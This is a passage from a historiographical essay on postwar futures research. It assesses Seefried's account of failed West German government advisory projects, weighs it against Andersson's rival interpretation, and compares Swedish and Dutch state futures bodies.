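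Even Theis complained that he could not understand the Centre's texts, and he soon left for a post at the University of Tübingen. In April 1973 a member of the Project Group said that the Centre merely restated the government's own ideas in its "inflated" language. A month later the ministries agreed to wind up EIPE. The Project Group found nothing in the final report that it could put directly into practice, though it considered the report a useful contribution to the debate about how officials make decisions.

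The Project Group now gave most of its attention to a study by the management consultants McKinsey, whose approach it called "pragmatic". McKinsey worked only in the Ministry of Agriculture, where it developed a procedure that linked programme planning to the budget. The government implemented this procedure.

### Method or politics

Seefried attributes the failure to problems with the advice itself and to politics. Both politicians and the researchers themselves expected too much of the researchers. The researchers' cybernetic jargon meant little to a civil service made up mostly of lawyers, and they tried to quantify political decisions that nobody can fully model. On the political side, ministries feared losing influence, and people mocked the planning department in cabinet as a "child's steam engine". Helmut Schmidt, the finance minister, blocked a direct link between financial planning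 and the Chancellery's plans. By the summer of 1971 there was too little money for all the promised reforms, and the oil crisis of 1973 worsened the shortage.

The dates rule out some of these reasons. The oil crisis began in October 1973, five months after the ministries had agreed to end EIPE. The budget shortfall came only a few months after the PLABUND contract, but the government kept paying for another two years. A shortage of money may have hurt BESI, which lost the last of its funding in 1974, but it explains little about why EIPE ended.

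An earlier project, which failed while planning was still in favour, suggests that the method was at fault. In 1968 the Chancellery asked the Study Group for Systems Research, an institute in Heidelberg, to analyse how the Chancellery worked. The group received over 1.1 million marks and produced twelve abstract models of the Chancellery's functions. Officials complained that ten volumes of reports contained little they could use. Ehmke and Jochimsen, then at the height of their influence, defended the group, but Jochimsen too came to prefer the more practical work of a firm of office consultants. The group disbanded its project team at the end of 1970. Its director, Helmut Krauch, told Jungk that hardly anything had come of their effort. Krauch had made matters worse by telling *Der Spiegel* that the Chancellery's lawyers were old-fashioned and needed retraining.

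The transport project, ZIEBUV, partly succeeded, although it came from the same institute under the same contract and Koelle, the keenest modeller of all, led it. In 1974 an official in the Transport Ministry found many valuable suggestions in the report, and the ministry used the report's systems of goals when it updated the federal transport plan. His superior was less impressed and thought the models too formal to be worth extending for the time being. The article omits this partial success. The project's reception suggests that officials could tolerate the Centre's language and numbers when the work served a task of their own. The Transport Ministry had insisted from the start that the researchers concentrate on data processing.

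EIPE had also given up its simulation before the researchers entered the ministries, leaving only observation and interviews, which are ordinary social science methods. The claim that the Centre tried to calculate political decisions therefore fits BESI much better than EIPE, even though the Centre still hoped to turn EIPE's findings into a formal information system.

Better knowledge of government might not have saved the larger reform either. Its other advisers included Scharpf and the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, a former civil servant, yet Lukas writes that the administrative reform failed particularly quickly and with little public notice. This suggests that ministries could resist central coordination no matter who designed it, though the evidence is imperfect because many of the reformers also thought in terms of systems and feedback.

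EIPE's method most likely caused its political trouble. The method required officials to reveal how they used their discretion, so that their superiors could control it better, and offered them little in return. McKinsey's success is weaker evidence than it looks, because its consultants had an easier task. Officials also did not judge advice mainly by its accuracy. In 1970 the Swiss consultancy Prognos told the planning department to expect economic growth of 4.4 percent a year for the next ten to fifteen years. The department was broadly satisfied with the study, and a few years later the oil crisis made the forecast obsolete.

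### Mackensen's paper and *The Limits to Growth*

Seefried argues that the Centre learned from its problems. Her main evidence is a 1975 policy paper by the Centre's deputy chairman, the sociologist Rainer Mackensen. He wanted futures research to prepare political decisions in the interest of the population. He thought researchers should ask how possible developments would affect people's lives, how they looked in light of different goals, and how far public decisions could influence them. Helping many people to cope with their lives mattered more to him than an "impressive demonstration of technical capacity". He kept systems analysis as one of several methods.

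The paper is far more cautious than anything Koelle wrote in 1968. But Koelle had resigned as chairman early in 1973, and Klages left soon afterwards, so the Centre's views changed partly because its leaders did. Mackensen also needed to win commissions. In 1975 the Centre dismissed half its staff for lack of them, and a modest, socially useful kind of futures research may have looked easier to fund. Still, the Centre's researchers had learned something. Koelle himself had scaled down his survey, and the follow-up to ZIEBUV added scenarios and a Delphi survey to its computer model. The more modest approach did not bring financial security, and the institute that succeeded the Centre closed in 1982 after the Berlin government stopped its basic funding during another recession.

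Meanwhile, *The Limits to Growth* (1972) had given futures researchers a different reason to change. The book, by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a computer model of the world to argue that population and industry could not keep growing on a finite planet. Seefried sees it as a breakthrough for new ways of thinking about the future, but notes that it combined deep doubts about growth and technology with the old faith in simulation and global planning. Koelle welcomed it as a giant step forward in simulating complex systems. Others at the Centre criticised its model as rigid and its view of poor countries as neo-colonial.

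The book cannot have started the turn to ecology on its own. Koelle had at first left the environment off his list of goals, but in the 1971 survey the largest group of respondents, 8 percent, expected its protection to be Western Europe's most important goal by 2000. The book made modellers worry about growth, which most of them had taken for granted, but it did not discredit computer models. A researcher who stopped believing in growth might still believe in steering, which is the belief that EIPE could have weakened.

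Seefried calls the trouble with government advice only "one reason" for the change across the field, and her evidence supports no more than that. The link is clear at the Centre, which depended on government contracts and lost them, though Seefried also points to the growth debate and to pressure from the left of the field. She finds that West German futures researchers advised the government most actively on research planning, which the article hardly discusses. Researchers in Paris or California had little reason to change their minds because a project had failed in Bonn. To explain their change in the same way, a historian would have to find similar failures in their own dealings with government.

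## How Seefried and other historians have extended and disputed the account since 2014

In 2015 Seefried published the full study behind her article as *Zukünfte. Aufstieg und Krise der Zukunftsforschung 1945-1980*. The subtitle means "rise and crisis of futures research". A revised and expanded English edition, *Shaping Tomorrow's World*, came out in May 2024. It takes account of newer research, and its title no longer includes the word "crisis". Half of the article is about advice to the West German government, but the English book covers that advice in one of its ten chapters, together with the history of the West German institutes and their quarrels. Other chapters cover the journalists who helped create the field, forecasting in the socialist states, and international networks such as the World Futures Studies Federation and the Club of Rome, which commissioned *The Limits to Growth*.

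### The 1970s as a series of turns

The article presents the early 1970s mainly as a loss of confidence, but in the book Seefried divides the decade into several "turns". In the environmental turn, futurists took up ecology and began to question growth. She calls this turn rather abrupt and, in her survey, dates it to 1970/71. In the global turn, futurists stopped seeing the world as a contest between East and West, and researchers from poorer countries joined their networks. The pragmatic turn mostly affected the modellers and forecasters, who recognised the limits of their methods and made more use of written scenarios and workshops for ordinary people. In the late 1970s, parts of the Western field took an economic turn and looked to new technology as a source of growth.

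This describes the decade better than a single loss of confidence does, since a researcher who gave up on computer models might have become more hopeful about citizens' workshops. But the pragmatic turn largely extends the article's argument about the Centre Berlin to the whole field, and it has the same weakness. Seefried calls the change a learning process, but views at the Centre changed partly because the leaders left. She also cites the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that paradigms often change when a new generation takes over, and a field can change that way without anyone learning much.

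The turns also leave the field's decline unexplained. Around 1970, publishers brought out 80 to 120 books a year on the future in English alone, yet by the end of the 1970s scientists and the public were losing interest. Seefried still treats the reasons for this loss of interest as a question to answer. The crisis remains part of her account because a field can become more varied while losing its audience.

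Historians also disagree about the period more generally. Fernando Esposito argues that the once open future closed again in the 1970s and 1980s, and points to the slogan "no future" as a sign of a wider mood. Others, including Seefried, think people revised the idea of progress without giving it up, for example in debates about ecological modernisation.

### Are the approaches thought styles?

The article sorts futures researchers into three approaches. In the books, Seefried calls these "thought styles", a term from the Polish physician Ludwik Fleck, who argued in 1935 that scientists perceive what they study as their group has trained them to. She uses the term to stress that researchers' backgrounds and politics shaped what they took to be knowledge of the future.

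A reviewer in *Historische Zeitschrift* called the work a milestone in a young field, in a line Seefried's English publisher chose to quote. The sociologist Christian Dayé, in *A Movement Matured* (2023), calls her analysis very informative but objects that she doesn't use "thought style" as Fleck did. For Fleck, a statement can be true or false only within a particular style, and people trained in one style fail to understand statements that depend on the background knowledge of another. Dayé also points out that the article and the German book use the same threefold scheme under different labels.

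The objection seems right, and the article's plainer word, "approaches", was better than "thought styles". De Jouvenel and Jungk understood the forecasters well enough to argue with them and, in Jungk's case, to borrow from them. Seefried herself says she uses the two terms interchangeably, which she could hardly do if she meant Fleck's concept in full.

### How Western was it?

A group of researchers in Prague around the philosopher Radovan Richta provides the best test of whether futures research was "Western," as the article's title calls it. In 1966 they published a book that appeared in English as *Civilization at the Crossroads*. According to Andersson, they argued that industry and society had changed so much that Marxism had to make room for individuality and creativity. Seefried, drawing on the historian Vítězslav Sommer, adds that the group questioned the doctrine that history leads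 to communism. The group therefore shared the field's belief in many possible futures.

The group also had an audience in the West. Richta contributed a summary of the book to the Mankind 2000 volume that Jungk and Galtung edited, Flechtheim published the group's work in his journal *Futurum*, and Daniel Bell discussed it. Seefried says the work influenced some West German futurists. After the Warsaw Pact invasion of August 1968, the authorities punished Richta, and Czechoslovak forecasting narrowed to economics. According to Andersson, the group could no longer take part in international work.

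Soviet forecasters, like Western researchers, hoped to steer society. Their field, known as *prognostik*, grew out of planning between the wars. After the Soviet leadership accepted cybernetics in the 1950s, forecasters tried to monitor social change with indicators, much as their Western colleagues did. One of them, Igor Bestuzhev-Lada, wanted to know how to get people "to act decisively in order to create their desired future". Andersson remarks that the phrase could have come from Helmer, but adds that such thinking had more sinister results in a state that often planned people's lives by force.

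The socialist states did not allow open talk of several futures. Futurists from both blocs met in Bucharest in 1972 to found the World Futures Studies Federation. The federation's early presidents told Andersson that a party representative there stood up and objected to the "s" in "futures" because it breached doctrine. Seefried concludes that "futures" became a key concept only in the West and in global networks. If so, "Western" describes fairly well where people could build public institutions on the idea of many futures, but it poorly describes where the idea had supporters, and even more poorly where people believed in steering. The English book only partly corrects this, since its section on forecasting in the socialist states takes up about fourteen of nearly 600 pages.

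Seefried argues that the field became global in the 1970s, when researchers from the Third World brought in their own knowledge and pressed for a fairer world economy. She also says that her book is not a global history and uses no primary sources from the Global South. Andersson's membership figures are a reason for caution about calling the field global. In 1980 the federation had 152 European members, 71 North Americans, 30 Africans and 30 Asians, so almost four fifths of those she lists came from Europe or North America. It had turned down an invitation to meet in Tanzania in 1973 because its scientific committee doubted that an African country could organise a conference. UNESCO twice refused the federation a higher consultative status, saying it did not represent the world well enough.

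Dayé tried to measure whether Western ideas still dominate. He searched a database of scientific literature for publications since 2010 on "futures research", "futures studies" or "futurology", and exported the 500 that the database ranked as most relevant. These cited 16,885 different works, and he kept the 37 that at least ten of the publications cited. He then counted how often each pair of these 37 works was cited in the same publication. If the field had split into rival camps, publications should often cite one camp's favourite works together and seldom cite them alongside those of other camps.

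The works formed four clusters, which Dayé labels by subject: the field's political programme, its theory of knowledge, scenarios, and methods in general. Authors often cited works from several clusters. Writers of non-Western origin were prominent, and Dayé concludes that the field has largely lost its Western centre, in both its ideas and its social structure.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. Sohail Inayatullah and Ziauddin Sardar wrote or co-wrote eight of the 37 works, so two people account for much of the non-Western presence. Dayé acknowledges that the database favours articles in English over books and other languages. A researcher in Cairo who publishes in Arabic would hardly appear in it, however central he was to the field. Wendell Bell's American textbook is by far the most cited work, with 98 citations.

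The list still includes de Jouvenel and Kahn, with 19 and 17 citations, but no work by Helmer, Jungk or Flechtheim has as many as ten. The study therefore can't show whether the old divisions have ended or whether authors have mostly stopped reading one side. Citations from after 2010 also can't establish whether separate thought styles existed in the 1960s.

### Control or imagination

Jenny Andersson wrote the main rival account. In her 2012 article, and at greater length in *The Future of the World* (2018), she describes a struggle between people who wanted to control the future and people who wanted to imagine a different one. She treats forecasting as an instrument of the Cold War order, and futures studies as a revolt against it that drew on the peace and environmental movements. Delphi became a symbol of what the rebels disliked, because researchers used it to ask experts how probable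 a nuclear war was without ever asking whether anyone wanted one.

The Dutch futurist Fred Polak plays a larger part in Andersson's account than in Seefried's. In 1955 Polak argued that images of the future pull a society towards them, and that for the first time in three thousand years people had no hopeful ones left. He blamed the two superpowers' forecasters, among others. Andersson groups Polak with Jungk and Flechtheim because all three had direct experience of the Nazi takeover in Europe and asked afterwards whether the future could still be a source of hope.

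Seefried reviewed Andersson's book critically in 2020, and in her 2024 introduction she writes that some of its theses echo hers. But Andersson had already set out the division between control and imagination in 2012, a year before Seefried's article, and in the same text thanked Seefried for sharing work in progress. The two historians seem to have developed their accounts in parallel.

Seefried and Andersson also disagree about who made the field. Seefried attributes to Andersson and the historian Kaya Tolon the claim that futures studies was exclusively a project of the social sciences. She rejects it, pointing to the role of cybernetics and systems analysis. The Centre Berlin's staffing, with many engineers and few social scientists, supports her view. But Andersson doesn't make the claim in that form in her 2012 article, where she distinguishes mathematicians, astrophysicists and nuclear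 scientists from the sociologists around Daniel Bell. Judging by that article, she and Seefried differ mostly in emphasis.

According to Seefried, Andersson and her colleagues at Sciences Po in Paris dispute Koselleck's view that belief in destiny faded around 1800, arguing that ideas of fate survived and shaped parts of futures research. Andersson had already argued that the large shifts Koselleck described "do not make much sense" for the decades after 1945, when several attitudes to the future existed at once and fear of catastrophe grew.

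She is right that the attitudes overlapped, but fear of catastrophe is weaker evidence of a belief in fate. *The Limits to Growth* predicted collapse unless people changed their behaviour and, as Seefried notes, was meant to provoke them into preventing it. Someone who thought the outcome was settled would not issue such a warning. Orthodox Marxism, which allows only one future, is a better example of a modern belief in fate.

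Andersson's two camps do little to explain researchers who changed their methods without changing sides, as some did at the Centre Berlin. Seefried's idea of a pragmatic turn explains them better.

### Sweden and the Netherlands as a check on West Germany

Seefried attributes the failures in Bonn to both faults in the method and political resistance. Andersson and Keizer (2014), in *Governing the future*, compare two other governments that tried to use futures research at about the same time, which lets readers see whether the same causes applied elsewhere.

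In the Netherlands, the sociologist Willem Hofstee wanted social scientists to help plan for the long term. An initial proposal in 1970 was for a powerful planning council. Working Group 2000, an alliance of church members and the New Left, attacked it as a pact between officials and experts, and the government settled for a weaker body, the Scientific Council for Government Policy, which began work in 1972. The council was to supply "information" rather than "advice", and the government had to respond to its reports within three months.

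In 1973 the Council set out to predict the future of Dutch society as a whole. It planned to combine sixteen studies of fields such as politics and administration, and recruited specialists in these fields but nobody from futures studies. Combining the results proved too difficult, so the Council renamed its "integral" study a "general" one. It also decided to extend current trends rather than develop alternative scenarios. "We are not capable of doing it differently," the chairman told the prime minister. The 1977 report offered two paths for the economy, one with growth of about 3 percent a year and one in which growth fell to zero by 2000. Prime Minister Joop den Uyl complained that it left out any political change or public reaction. After two smaller attempts in the early 1980s, the Council gave up futures studies.

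Sweden started in a similar way. In 1967 the Academy of Engineering Sciences proposed an institute for technological forecasting, and the left protested. But the Swedish critics had close ties to the ruling Social Democrats, and in 1969 Prime Minister Olof Palme appointed a working group under Alva Myrdal, a campaigner for disarmament. The group rejected prediction by experts and wanted futures studies to give citizens alternatives to debate. Part of its report circulated as a cartoon. The Secretariat for Futures Studies opened in February 1973, attached to the prime minister's office.

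The Secretariat's best-known report, *Solar vs Nuclear* (1978), described two energy systems that Sweden could build, what each would commit the country to, and which later choices each would rule out. The Secretariat did not estimate which system was more likely. The report sold 25,000 copies and prepared the ground for the 1980 referendum on nuclear power.

Andersson and Keizer conclude that the difference between Dutch failure and Swedish success is directly related to public participation. This is plausible as an explanation of the public debate, but the two bodies attempted different things. The Dutch Council made a forecast that readers could find unconvincing, while the Swedish Secretariat laid out options, which is easier to do well. The Council would not have learned from public hearings how to combine sixteen studies. The Swedish success also did not extend to government. The Liberal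 Party objected that the Social Democrats had set up an agency for socialist futures, parliament gained a representative in the Secretariat in 1975, and in 1979 a new centre-right government moved the Secretariat away from the prime minister's office. By 1985 it was an independent research institute.

Both of Seefried's causes therefore appear, but in different countries. The Dutch study failed mainly because of its method, much as the Berlin warning system did, and Andersson and Keizer give no sign that ministries sabotaged it. In Sweden the method worked for its purpose, but party politics weakened the link to government. Neither case had the particular problem seen in Bonn, where officials were asked to reveal how they used their discretion.

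The Dutch case also shows that a failure like the one in Bonn could happen elsewhere, as Seefried's wider claim requires. But the Dutch report came out in 1977, too late to be one of the original causes. The Dutch Council, backed by an act of parliament, could turn to ordinary policy advice when its forecasting failed, whereas the Centre Berlin depended on contracts and had no such fallback.
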